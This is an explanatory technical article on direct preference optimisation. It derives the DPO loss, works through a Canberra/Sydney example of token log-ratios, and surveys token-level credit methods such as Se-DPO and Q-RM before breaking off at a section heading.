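# Token-level direct preference optimisation and the comparison of spans of unequal length

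## Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has judged one response to be better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the usual method of fitting a model to human judgements. RLHF first trains a separate reward model to predict which responses people like, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score well. DPO replaces both steps by training the language model to minimise a single number, called the loss.

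Each judgement in the training data covers a whole response and does not record which words made one response better than the other. Token-level DPO is a family of methods that apply the preference to smaller pieces of text, down to single words. These methods have to handle pieces of one response that may have no obvious counterpart in the other, because the two responses usually differ in length and diverge after a few words.

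In the original tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the reinforcement learning it replaced. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summary to a human-written one about 61% of the time, against 57% for a model trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2, all from late 2025, among the models whose developers still used DPO or a close relative. He thinks DPO produces a good model but not the best one, and that most large laboratories have the engineers to use a more demanding method.

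### How a language model scores a response

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It writes a response one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on the prefix, which is the prompt plus the response so far. It then draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the prefix. It repeats this until it produces a token that marks the end of the response.

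The probability of a whole response is therefore a product, with one factor for each token. In the notation of Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, a response $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$ has probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the response tokens before it. The letter $\pi$ stands for the policy, a term from reinforcement learning that here means the language model in training. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

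$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Each term in the sum depends on the prefix before its token, so "Sydney" has a different probability after "The capital is" than after "The capital is the city of".

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing"). Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example adapted from a public dataset of dialogues. A user asks whether garlic helps with colds. The chosen reply is "It can be helpful against colds, but may make you stink." The rejected reply describes garlic as one of the best natural antibiotics and offers a guess that it would help. It is 22 words long, twice the length of the chosen reply.

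Annotators can produce preference pairs by comparing two responses directly or by ranking a larger set. A ranking of four responses, for example, yields six pairs. Rankings can also come from user votes on Reddit and StackExchange, although users didn't cast them for this purpose. Increasingly, language models judge the responses, as in the UltraFeedback dataset, where GPT-4 ranked responses from a range of other models.

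To learn from these judgements, DPO needs a rule that connects them to numbers. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons. The model supposes that each response has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the two scores as follows:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

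The function $\sigma$ is the logistic sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both does not change the predicted preference. The DPO derivation depends on this property.

### From the KL-regularised objective to the loss

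The derivation starts from the goal of RLHF, which is to find the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The first term is the average reward of the responses that the policy writes. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree everywhere and positive otherwise, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of disagreement. Without the penalty, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, a model would typically forget much of its earlier training while it chased reward on a small set of preference data. Rafailov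 and colleagues add that a learned reward is accurate only for text like that on which it was trained, and that an unchecked policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

This problem has an exact solution. Since the KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's responses, both terms fit under one average, and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

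The denominator on the right is the reference model's probability for a response, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. These products do not sum to one over all responses, so they do not yet form a probability distribution. Dividing by their sum, the partition function

$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

repairs that. The quantity to minimise is now a KL divergence between $\pi$ and the repaired distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, which the choice of $\pi$ cannot affect. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the best policy for the reward $r$ is

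$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The formula is impractical to use directly because $Z(x)$ sums over every response the model could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $4 \times 10^{37}$ responses of eight tokens alone.

DPO gets round this by reading the solution backwards, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, puts it. Given a policy, one can ask which reward would have made it optimal. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

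$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The partition function is still there. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and in that difference the term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \beta \log Z(x).$$

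The $\beta \log Z(x)$ terms cancel because both responses answer the same prompt $x$. If they answered different prompts $x$ and $x'$, the difference would still contain $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log Z(x')$, which would be as intractable as either term alone.

Dropping the partition function does not narrow the range of preferences that DPO can represent. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy. If the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability, each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is the one DPO learns.

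The last step puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the optimal policy and asks it to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. For one pair the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

and training minimises its average over the dataset. The expression inside the sigmoid is the margin: the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score.

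The reference model is normally the model produced by earlier supervised training on example answers. If the preference data came from another model that is no longer available, Rafailov and colleagues first train a substitute on the chosen responses. The reference model never changes, so its probabilities need to be computed only once. Lambert estimates that storing them cuts peak memory by about half.

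### A worked example

In an example preference pair, the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?", the chosen response is "The capital is Canberra." and the rejected response is "The capital is the city of Sydney." If each word and each full stop counts as one token, the chosen response has five tokens and the rejected response has eight.

The log-probability of a response is a sum over tokens, and so is the log of the ratio between policy and reference. Each term is a token log-ratio: the log of the policy's probability for that token divided by the reference model's probability for it, given the same prefix. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, write the DPO loss in this way, as a sum of $N$ terms for the chosen response minus a sum of $M$ terms for the rejected one, and go on to interpret the terms as rewards for single tokens. Nothing in the formula requires $N$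 and $M$ to be equal. Suppose that some way into training the log-ratios stand as follows (the numbers are illustrative and come from no real model):

| Position | Chosen token | Log-ratio | Rejected token | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | 0.1 | The | 0.1 |
| 2 | capital | 0 | capital | 0 |
| 3 | is | 0.1 | is | 0.1 |
| 4 | Canberra | 0.8 | the | −0.2 |
| 5 | . | 0 | city | −0.1 |
| 6 | | | of | −0.1 |
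| 7 | | | Sydney | −0.6 |
| 8 | | | . | 0 |
| Total | | 1.0 | | −0.8 |

A log-ratio of 0 means training has not changed the token's probability. The 0.8 for "Canberra" means the policy gives the word about 2.2 times the probability that the reference model gives it after "The capital is". The −0.6 for "Sydney" means the policy gives that word a little over half its reference probability. As a whole, the chosen response is about 2.7 times as probable as it was before training, and the rejected response is about 45% as probable.

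The difference between the totals is 1.0 − (−0.8) = 1.8. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the scaled margin is 0.18. The sigmoid of 0.18 is about 0.545, which is the probability that the model, treated as a Bradley–Terry scorer, now assigns to the recorded preference. The loss is the negative log of this probability, about 0.607. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model were identical, so every log-ratio was 0 and the loss was $\log 2$, about 0.693.

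These figures depend heavily on $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, and Jurafsky and Martin give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that $\beta$ changes the effective size of each training step. This makes the common account, which Lambert follows, incomplete, since it says only that a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model and a small one lets it move further away. At a fixed learning rate, a very small $\beta$ leaves the policy almost where it began. As $\beta$ increases, the distance from the reference model peaks at some intermediate value and then shrinks again. Losses also can't be compared between runs with different $\beta$. For the same model, the log-ratios in the table give a loss of 0.684 at $\beta$ = 0.01, 0.607 at 0.1 and 0.341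 at 0.5.

The loss also depends only on the difference between the totals, so totals of −0.2 and −2.0 would again give 0.607, although the policy would then have made the correct answer less probable than it was before training. This happens in practice. Lambert describes a run on a one-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the margin widened while the log-probability of the chosen responses could still drift down.

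What the loss does to individual tokens is visible in its gradient, the direction in which training moves the model's parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big],$$

where $m$ is the scaled margin. The bracket raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ is close to 1 when the model ranks the pair badly wrong and close to 0 when it ranks the pair clearly right; here it is about 0.455. The weight matters. Rafailov and colleagues found that a cruder method without it could wreck a model, and their samples include summaries that consist mostly of the word "when".

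The whole pair shares one such weight, so every token of the chosen response gets an upward push with the same coefficient, 0.1 × 0.455, or about 0.046, and every token of the rejected response gets a downward push with that coefficient. The two pushes cancel exactly for "The capital is", because the words and their prefixes are the same in both responses. After that the responses diverge, and "the", "city" and "of" get a downward push with the same coefficient as "Sydney", even though those three words contain no mistake. "The capital is the city of Canberra." would have been a correct answer, and it begins with the same six tokens as the rejected response. Swapping the log-ratios of "of" and "Sydney" in the table would not change the loss.

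Each pair has a single label, which cannot separate the wrong word from the harmless words around it, so the example does not show which tokens determined the preference. It also does not show how to compare one token with four. "Canberra" has a log-ratio of 0.8, while the four log-ratios for "the city of Sydney" sum to −1.0, and three of those four tokens follow text that does not appear in the chosen response.

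## DPO read as a sum of token rewards

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues read each token log-ratio, multiplied by $\beta$, as the reward that DPO implicitly assigns to that token. With $\beta$ = 0.1, this reward is 0.08 for "Canberra" and −0.06 for "Sydney". The original derivation of DPO does not support this reading, because it treats a whole response as a single choice. *From r to Q* derives the same loss from a series of choices, one per token.

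### Generation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning describes a series of choices as a Markov decision process, which has states, actions, a rule that determines the next state, and a reward for each action. When a language model writes, the state $s_t$ is the prefix, the action $a_t$ is the next token, and the next state is always the prefix with that token added. In the worked example, the full stop ends the process.

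Each token has a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, and a response's reward is the sum over its tokens. A reward is called dense when it is given at many tokens. RLHF normally gives the whole learned reward at the last token, even though its reinforcement learning algorithm works token by token.

A token can be a good choice because it earns a reward at once or because it leads somewhere good. The value $V^*(s)$ is the total future reward, minus the KL penalty, that the optimal policy expects from the prefix $s$. The function $Q^*(s,a)$ scores a particular next token $a$ by its immediate reward, its probability under the reference model and the value of the prefix it leads to:

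$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}).$$

This is a Bellman equation, which defines the worth of a choice now through the worth of the position that follows. The value and the optimal policy then follow from $Q^*$:

$$V^*(s_t) = \beta \log \sum_{a} e^{Q^*(s_t,a)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) = e^{(Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_t))/\beta}.$$

The value is zero once the response has ended. Researchers call these functions "soft" because $V^*$ is a smoothed maximum of the $Q^*$ scores, and it approaches the ordinary maximum as $\beta$ shrinks.

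Suppose a response has reached "The capital is the city of", the reference model gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 each, and a full stop is certain to follow. The only reward is 0.1 for the full stop that completes a correct answer. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the value is 0.1 after "Canberra" and 0 after "Sydney". Before either word is written, it is $0.1 \times \log(0.5e + 0.5)$, or about 0.062. The optimal policy gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.73 and "Sydney" 0.27.

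### From values to token log-ratios

Rafailov and colleagues invert the Bellman equation, solving it for the reward:

$$r(s_t,a_t) = Q^*(s_t,a_t) - \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) - V^*(s_{t+1}).$$

The formula for the optimal policy gives $Q^*(s_t,a_t) = \beta \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) + V^*(s_t)$. Substituting this and rearranging produces the central identity:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

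The right-hand side is the token's advantage, which is its own reward plus the change in value it causes. In the small case above, "Sydney" earns no reward, but the value falls from 0.062 to 0 when the policy writes it. Its implicit token reward is therefore −0.062 and its log-ratio is −0.62, close to the −0.6 in the worked example. The full stop after "Canberra" earns 0.1, but the value falls from 0.1 to 0, so its log-ratio is 0. So the log-ratios assign credit to the word that determined the reward rather than to the full stop, where the reward arrives.

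Adding the identity over a whole response of $T$ tokens makes the intermediate values cancel, since each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus. The value at the end is zero, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) = V^*(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Here $s_0$ is the prompt, and $V^*(s_0)$ equals the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ from the original derivation. It cancels between the two responses as before, which leaves the ordinary DPO loss. The chosen response may have five tokens and the rejected one eight, because the intermediate values cancel within each response separately. The argument requires complete responses, because a sum that stopped at "the city of" would still contain the value of that prefix.

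### Reward shaping

The identity has the form of potential-based reward shaping, which was already well known in reinforcement learning. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that adding $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the reward at every step does not change the optimal policy, for any function $\Phi$ of the state. The implicit token reward is the original reward shaped with $\Phi = V^*$.

Rafailov and colleagues treat rewards that differ only by shaping as equivalent. They prove that DPO can represent any dense reward up to this equivalence, provided both responses start from the same prompt and run to their end. Watson, Huang and Heess had already derived the shaped reward in 2023 for learning from demonstrations. Rafailov and colleagues add a proof that shaping also leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, because the added terms cancel along each response just as the values do.

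Two different rewards can therefore lead to the same trained model. For example, one might penalise the word "Sydney" directly, while another might penalise only the full stop that completes the wrong answer. DPO expresses both through the same log-ratios, so we cannot tell from them which reward the annotator had in mind.

The paper also proves that rewards and $Q^*$ functions correspond one-to-one. The proof works backwards from the ends of responses, which is possible because a growing text never returns to an earlier prefix. It follows that any language model is already optimal for some token reward, though that reward may not be a desirable one. Training has to find a reward that fits human preferences, and how closely it fits depends on the data.

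### What a preference pair leaves open

A single pair leaves a great deal open. In the worked example, one can move −0.5 of log-ratio from "Sydney" to the "the" that follows "is":

| Rejected token | Log-ratio | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| the | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| city | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| of | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Sydney | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Whole response | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The difference between the two responses is still 1.8 and the loss is still 0.607, but the policies would behave differently. The original policy still writes "the" about 82% as often as before, then mostly avoids "Sydney". The altered policy has learned to avoid a harmless phrase. It writes "the" only half as often as before, but after "the city of" it continues with "Sydney" about 90% as often as the reference model does.

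Shaping is a separate source of ambiguity because it concerns different rewards that lead to the same policy, whereas here the policies themselves differ. The preference probabilities for every possible pair of responses would determine the policy and therefore every log-ratio, but a dataset contains only a minute fraction of those pairs. A second pair in which annotators preferred "The capital is the city of Canberra." to the rejected response would help, because the log-ratios of the first six tokens would cancel and the loss would act on the city names.

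Differences in credit within a response must therefore come from other examples and from how learning on one prefix carries over to another. *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation* (2025) concludes that DPO needs a large dataset to learn token rewards. In its example, a function has a mistake in line 16, and the loss also lowers the probability of the lines after it, even though a correct program would contain them.

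### Beam search and falling likelihoods

The identity also has consequences for whole responses, and Rafailov and colleagues tested two of them on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained to summarise Reddit posts.

The first concerns search. Some systems look several tokens ahead for the continuation with the highest reward plus the highest value at its end, and train a separate model to estimate that value. Substituting the identity for the rewards cancels the values again and leaves the log-probability of the continuation under the optimal policy. If DPO has found that policy, searching for the most probable continuation is equivalent to searching for the one with the highest sum of reward and final value.

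The experiment used beam search, which keeps several partial responses at each step and extends the most probable ones. GPT-4 compared the results for 256 held-out posts with the preferred summaries in the dataset. At three settings of $\beta$, keeping five candidates raised the win rate by 10–15% over keeping one. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which is typical of over-optimising an imperfect reward. The gain fits the theory, but beam search uses only sums of log-probabilities, so the gain would be the same if the model assigned credit to the wrong tokens within each sum.

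The other consequence explains why DPO can make chosen responses less probable, as in the Olmo run that Lambert describes. At any prefix, the average implicit token reward over the reference model's own choices is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

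This is zero when training starts and negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference model. For the two cities, the log-ratios are 0.38 and −0.62, and their average is −0.12 even though the policy has improved. Developers commonly train the reference model with supervised learning on the chosen responses, which makes those responses typical of its output. The average reward of the chosen responses then has to fall.

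In the Pythia runs, the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected responses both fell after such preparation, while the margin between them grew. Without it, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the rewards of chosen responses stayed above zero. A negative implicit reward in a chosen response is therefore not evidence of a bad token.

### Which tokens receive the credit

To examine single tokens, Rafailov and colleagues used a post by someone who had been offered $38,000 for an entry-level job. They compared a correct summary with a copy that changed the salary to 250k and the job to a management position. The implicit token rewards changed mainly at the two errors and hardly at all elsewhere, even on the correct words between them. In other examples, the rewards also flagged a false "busted knee" and a false "iPhone". The evidence is a few coloured examples with no error rate,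 and planted errors that contradict the post are probably easier to find than the faults of ordinary responses. Rafailov and colleagues call for a larger study.

Later examples are less encouraging. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows a response pair on which DPO gave nearly the same reward to every token. It gave less to some wrong tokens, such as "13", but missed subtler differences between the responses. In *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) show a school mathematics problem on which DPO gave its large rewards to line breaks, in both the chosen and the rejected answer, and little to key figures such as "$7" and "$133". Both works use their example to introduce a competing method, so these examples, like the planted errors, are not a random sample.

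Chen and colleagues see the cause in the double role of the policy, which has to write text and score it with the same probabilities. A confident mistake can then receive a high reward. Their own reward model, Q-RM, learns token scores from the same preference pairs but does not write text. They used several kinds of reward to train a small Llama model by reinforcement learning and measured how many mathematics problems it solved at the first attempt, averaged over two test sets:

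| Reward | PPO | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| One score per response | 46.7% | 48.6% |
| DPO token rewards | 48.0% | 47.6% |
| Q-RM token rewards | 52.6% | 53.3% |

Training with DPO's token rewards worked better than training with a single score per response under PPO, but worse under REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm. Ordinary DPO training, without reinforcement learning, reached 49.0%. On one test set, DPO's rewards distinguished chosen from rejected responses better than Q-RM's did, although training with them produced a weaker model. The sum of the token rewards can evidently rank responses well even when the separate rewards are poor guides to individual tokens.

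### Sensitivity to wording

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO's implicit reward with an explicit reward model, which adds a small output layer to the same language model and computes one score from its internal representation of the response. Earlier work had found that the implicit kind usually ranks new responses less accurately, although both can be trained on the same pairs with the same loss. The implicit reward's dependence on exact words may be part of the reason.

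To find out why, they calculated how one training step on a pair changes the reward of a different response. In an explicit model, the reward rises if the internal representation of that response resembles the chosen one more than the rejected one. Since these representations capture meaning, what the model learns from one wording can carry over to others. In an implicit model, the change also depends on whether the tokens match, and it can have the wrong sign if they don't. For example, making "Canberra" more probable after "The capital is" lowers the probability of other words that could come next, including "the", which could begin the equally correct "the city of Canberra".

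In a controlled test, the researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four responses that agree with a statement over four that disagree. Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit models were correct about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had led the implicit models to rank the paraphrases in the wrong order.

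The effect was milder with ordinary data. Razin and colleagues trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and tested how often they ranked the chosen response first:

| Test responses | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The last row contradicts any simple verdict on implicit rewards, and the paper leaves the explanation to later work. The paper does rule out some other causes of the gap. One is that implicit models must learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. On a puzzle about finding a closed route through a graph, implicit models recognised correct routes with 99.3% accuracy but could not write a single one. Scoring at intermediate tokens did not cause the gap either, because explicit models trained to do that did not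 show the same weakness. All of these tests rank whole responses and do not measure token credit, so they only suggest why that credit might follow surface wording.

### Token credit that changes during training

Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, suggest that the high rewards on punctuation and line breaks may instead occur because the model has not finished learning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 2,000 UltraFeedback examples and recorded the implicit token rewards on 200 fixed examples at 15 points during training. They then selected the 20% of tokens with the largest rewards, positive or negative. Only 56% of these tokens were the same early and late in training.

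The overlap is well above the 20% expected by chance, so the early ranking already holds some information. The ranking also grew steadily more like the final one, which shows that credit stabilises but not that it goes to the right tokens. The reward models that Chen and colleagues used were also not at an early stage, because they had completed a full pass over their data, which was 45,364 pairs for the school mathematics problems.

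Most methods that weight tokens calculate the weights before training or take them from another model. Se-DPO recalculates them at every step. It multiplies each implicit token reward $\hat r_t$ by a credit $c_t$ before adding up the response, and ordinary DPO is the case in which every credit is 1. To choose the credits, Zhao and colleagues suppose that each $\hat r_t$ is a true reward $r_t^*$ plus independent noise with variance $\sigma_t^2$. They look for the credits that give the least noisy total while keeping $\sum_t c_t |r_t^*|$ fixed, and find

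$$c_t \propto \frac{|r_t^*|}{\sigma_t^2}.$$

Tokens with a large and reliable reward therefore count for more. Neither quantity on the right is observable, so the method uses the size of the current implicit reward in place of $|r_t^*|$ and the reference model's entropy in place of the noise. Entropy is high where many next tokens are plausible, and it had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the measured fluctuation of the rewards. A very small neural network learns to combine the two signals, and the method scales the credits so that they average 1 within each response.

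If credit is proportional to the size of the log-ratio, ignoring entropy, "Canberra" and "Sydney" in the worked example each get a credit of 4, while "city" and "of" get about 0.67. This is the desired result, but it depends on the log-ratios already being right. After the move of −0.5 described above, "the" would get a credit of about 4.7 and "Sydney" only 0.67, so the method would strengthen the mistake. The words "The capital is" also stop cancelling exactly, because the scaling differs between the five-token and eight-token responses.

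Giving each token its own credit also has a theoretical drawback, because it amounts to using a different KL coefficient at each position. The partition functions of the individual prefixes then no longer cancel once the responses diverge, and Zhao and colleagues omit them as an approximation. They also acknowledge that reward shaping allows the reward to be divided among tokens in other ways, and they adopt the log-ratios as a convention.

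In the main experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 60,000 preference pairs. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge model prefers its answers to those of a GPT-4 model, and MT-Bench rates answers out of 10:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 30.6% | 21.4% | 7.9 |
| DPO | 40.8% | 36.2% | 8.2 |
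| Credits fixed early in training | 41.2% | 38.3% | 8.1 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6% | 43.3% | 6.9 |

Se-DPO's answers on AlpacaEval were about 21% longer than DPO's, but Se-DPO still led by 47.4% to 38.2% after a correction for length. On two smaller models, it beat DPO by 3 to 6 points on both tests. The extra calculation lengthened training by about 7% for one of these models.

The comparison with fixed credits is the main evidence that credit has to keep changing, but it is weak because that variant froze its credits after about 4% of training, when the implicit rewards had barely moved from zero. Credits frozen halfway through training, or taken from a finished DPO model, would have made a harder test. The fall on MT-Bench to below the score of the model before preference training also needs an explanation. In a second run with a different source of preference labels, Se-DPO scored 7.4 overall,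 with scores above 9 for writing, role-play, science and the humanities, but 4.5 for reasoning, 4.6 for coding and 3.9 for mathematics.

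## Preferences between tokens that follow different text

Se-DPO omits the partition functions of individual prefixes as an approximation. These terms cancel exactly if two tokens follow the same prefix. But once the responses in a pair diverge, every later token in one response follows text that the other does not contain.

### Two tokens after the same prefix

Suppose an annotator reads a prefix $s$ and prefers the next token $a_w$ to the next token $a_l$. A natural score for a token is its own reward plus the value $V^*$ of the prefix it leads to. Rearranging the identity for the implicit token reward gives

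$$r(s,a) + V^*(sa) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} + V^*(s),$$

where $sa$ is the prefix with the token added. The last term is $\beta \log Z(s)$, and the partition function $Z(s)$ sums over every token that could come next. It depends on the prefix but not on the token, so it disappears when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one score from the other. With the model in training in place of the optimal policy, the loss is

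$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_w \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_w \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_l \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_l \mid s)}\right).$$

This is the DPO loss with a prefix in place of the prompt and a token in place of the response. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) derives ordinary DPO by the same cancellation, treating each whole response as one action and starting both actions from the same prompt.

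In the earlier case of "The capital is the city of", the reference model gives each city a probability of 0.5 and only a correct answer earns a reward. "Canberra" has a score of 0.1 and "Sydney" a score of 0. The optimal policy's log-ratios are 0.38 and −0.62, which differ by 1. Multiplying this by $\beta$ = 0.1 recovers the difference of 0.1 between the scores, because the value of the prefix cancels when one log-ratio is subtracted from the other.

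The worked example contains one comparison of this kind. After "The capital is", the chosen response continues with "Canberra" and the rejected one with "the". Their log-ratios of 0.8 and −0.2 give a scaled margin of 0.1 and a loss of 0.644. But the annotator never compared these two words, and "the" could have led to a correct answer.

If $a_l$ instead follows a different prefix $s'$, the difference between the scores also contains $V^*(s) - V^*(s')$, and neither value is practical to compute. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) points out the same obstacle for agents that act over several turns. For a loss that weights individual tokens, *TGDPO* (2025) shows that the leftover terms are one weighted $\log Z$ for each prefix of the chosen response, minus one for each prefix of the rejected response. The worked example has five such terms for the chosen response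 and eight for the rejected one. Both responses share the first four prefixes, from the bare prompt to "The capital is", but even the terms for these prefixes cancel only if their weights match.

### Comparing two spans

For a span that starts at prefix $s_i$ and ends at prefix $s_j$, adding up the implicit token rewards cancels the values in between:

$$\sum_{t=i}^{j-1} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = \sum_{t=i}^{j-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_j) - V^*(s_i).$$

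The sum is the span's true reward plus the value at its end minus the value at its start. Now take one span from each response, with true rewards $R_w$ and $R_l$, starts $s_w$ and $s_l$, and ends $e_w$ and $e_l$. The difference between their implicit rewards is

$$(R_w - R_l) + V^*(e_w) - V^*(e_l) - V^*(s_w) + V^*(s_l).$$

For whole responses, the start values cancel and the end values are zero. For spans with a common start, the start values cancel but the end values remain. For spans that follow different text, all four values generally remain.

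To put numbers on this, suppose that after "The capital is" the reference model writes "Canberra" or "the" with equal probability, and that "the" always leads to "the city of". The value after "The capital is" is then about 0.083. Comparing "Canberra" there with "Sydney" after "the city of" gives a different answer for each way of scoring the words:

| Score | "Canberra" | "Sydney" | Difference |
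|---|---|---|---|
| Reward within the span | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward plus value at the end | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Implicit reward, which also subtracts the value at the start | 0.017 | −0.062 | 0.079 |

The value terms remain here even though both spans are one token long, because the partition function $Z$ in token-level DPO changes with the prefix. *SDPO* (2025), a method for dialogue agents, cancels $Z$ by choosing segments with the same number of turns. This works because it normalises over histories and replies together, which gives the same $Z$ for every turn.

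Comparing the two full stops is misleading because both have an implicit reward of 0, although only the one after "Canberra" earns a true reward. Training on a preference for the first full stop would push apart two probabilities that the optimal policy leaves unchanged.

### The regret model of preference

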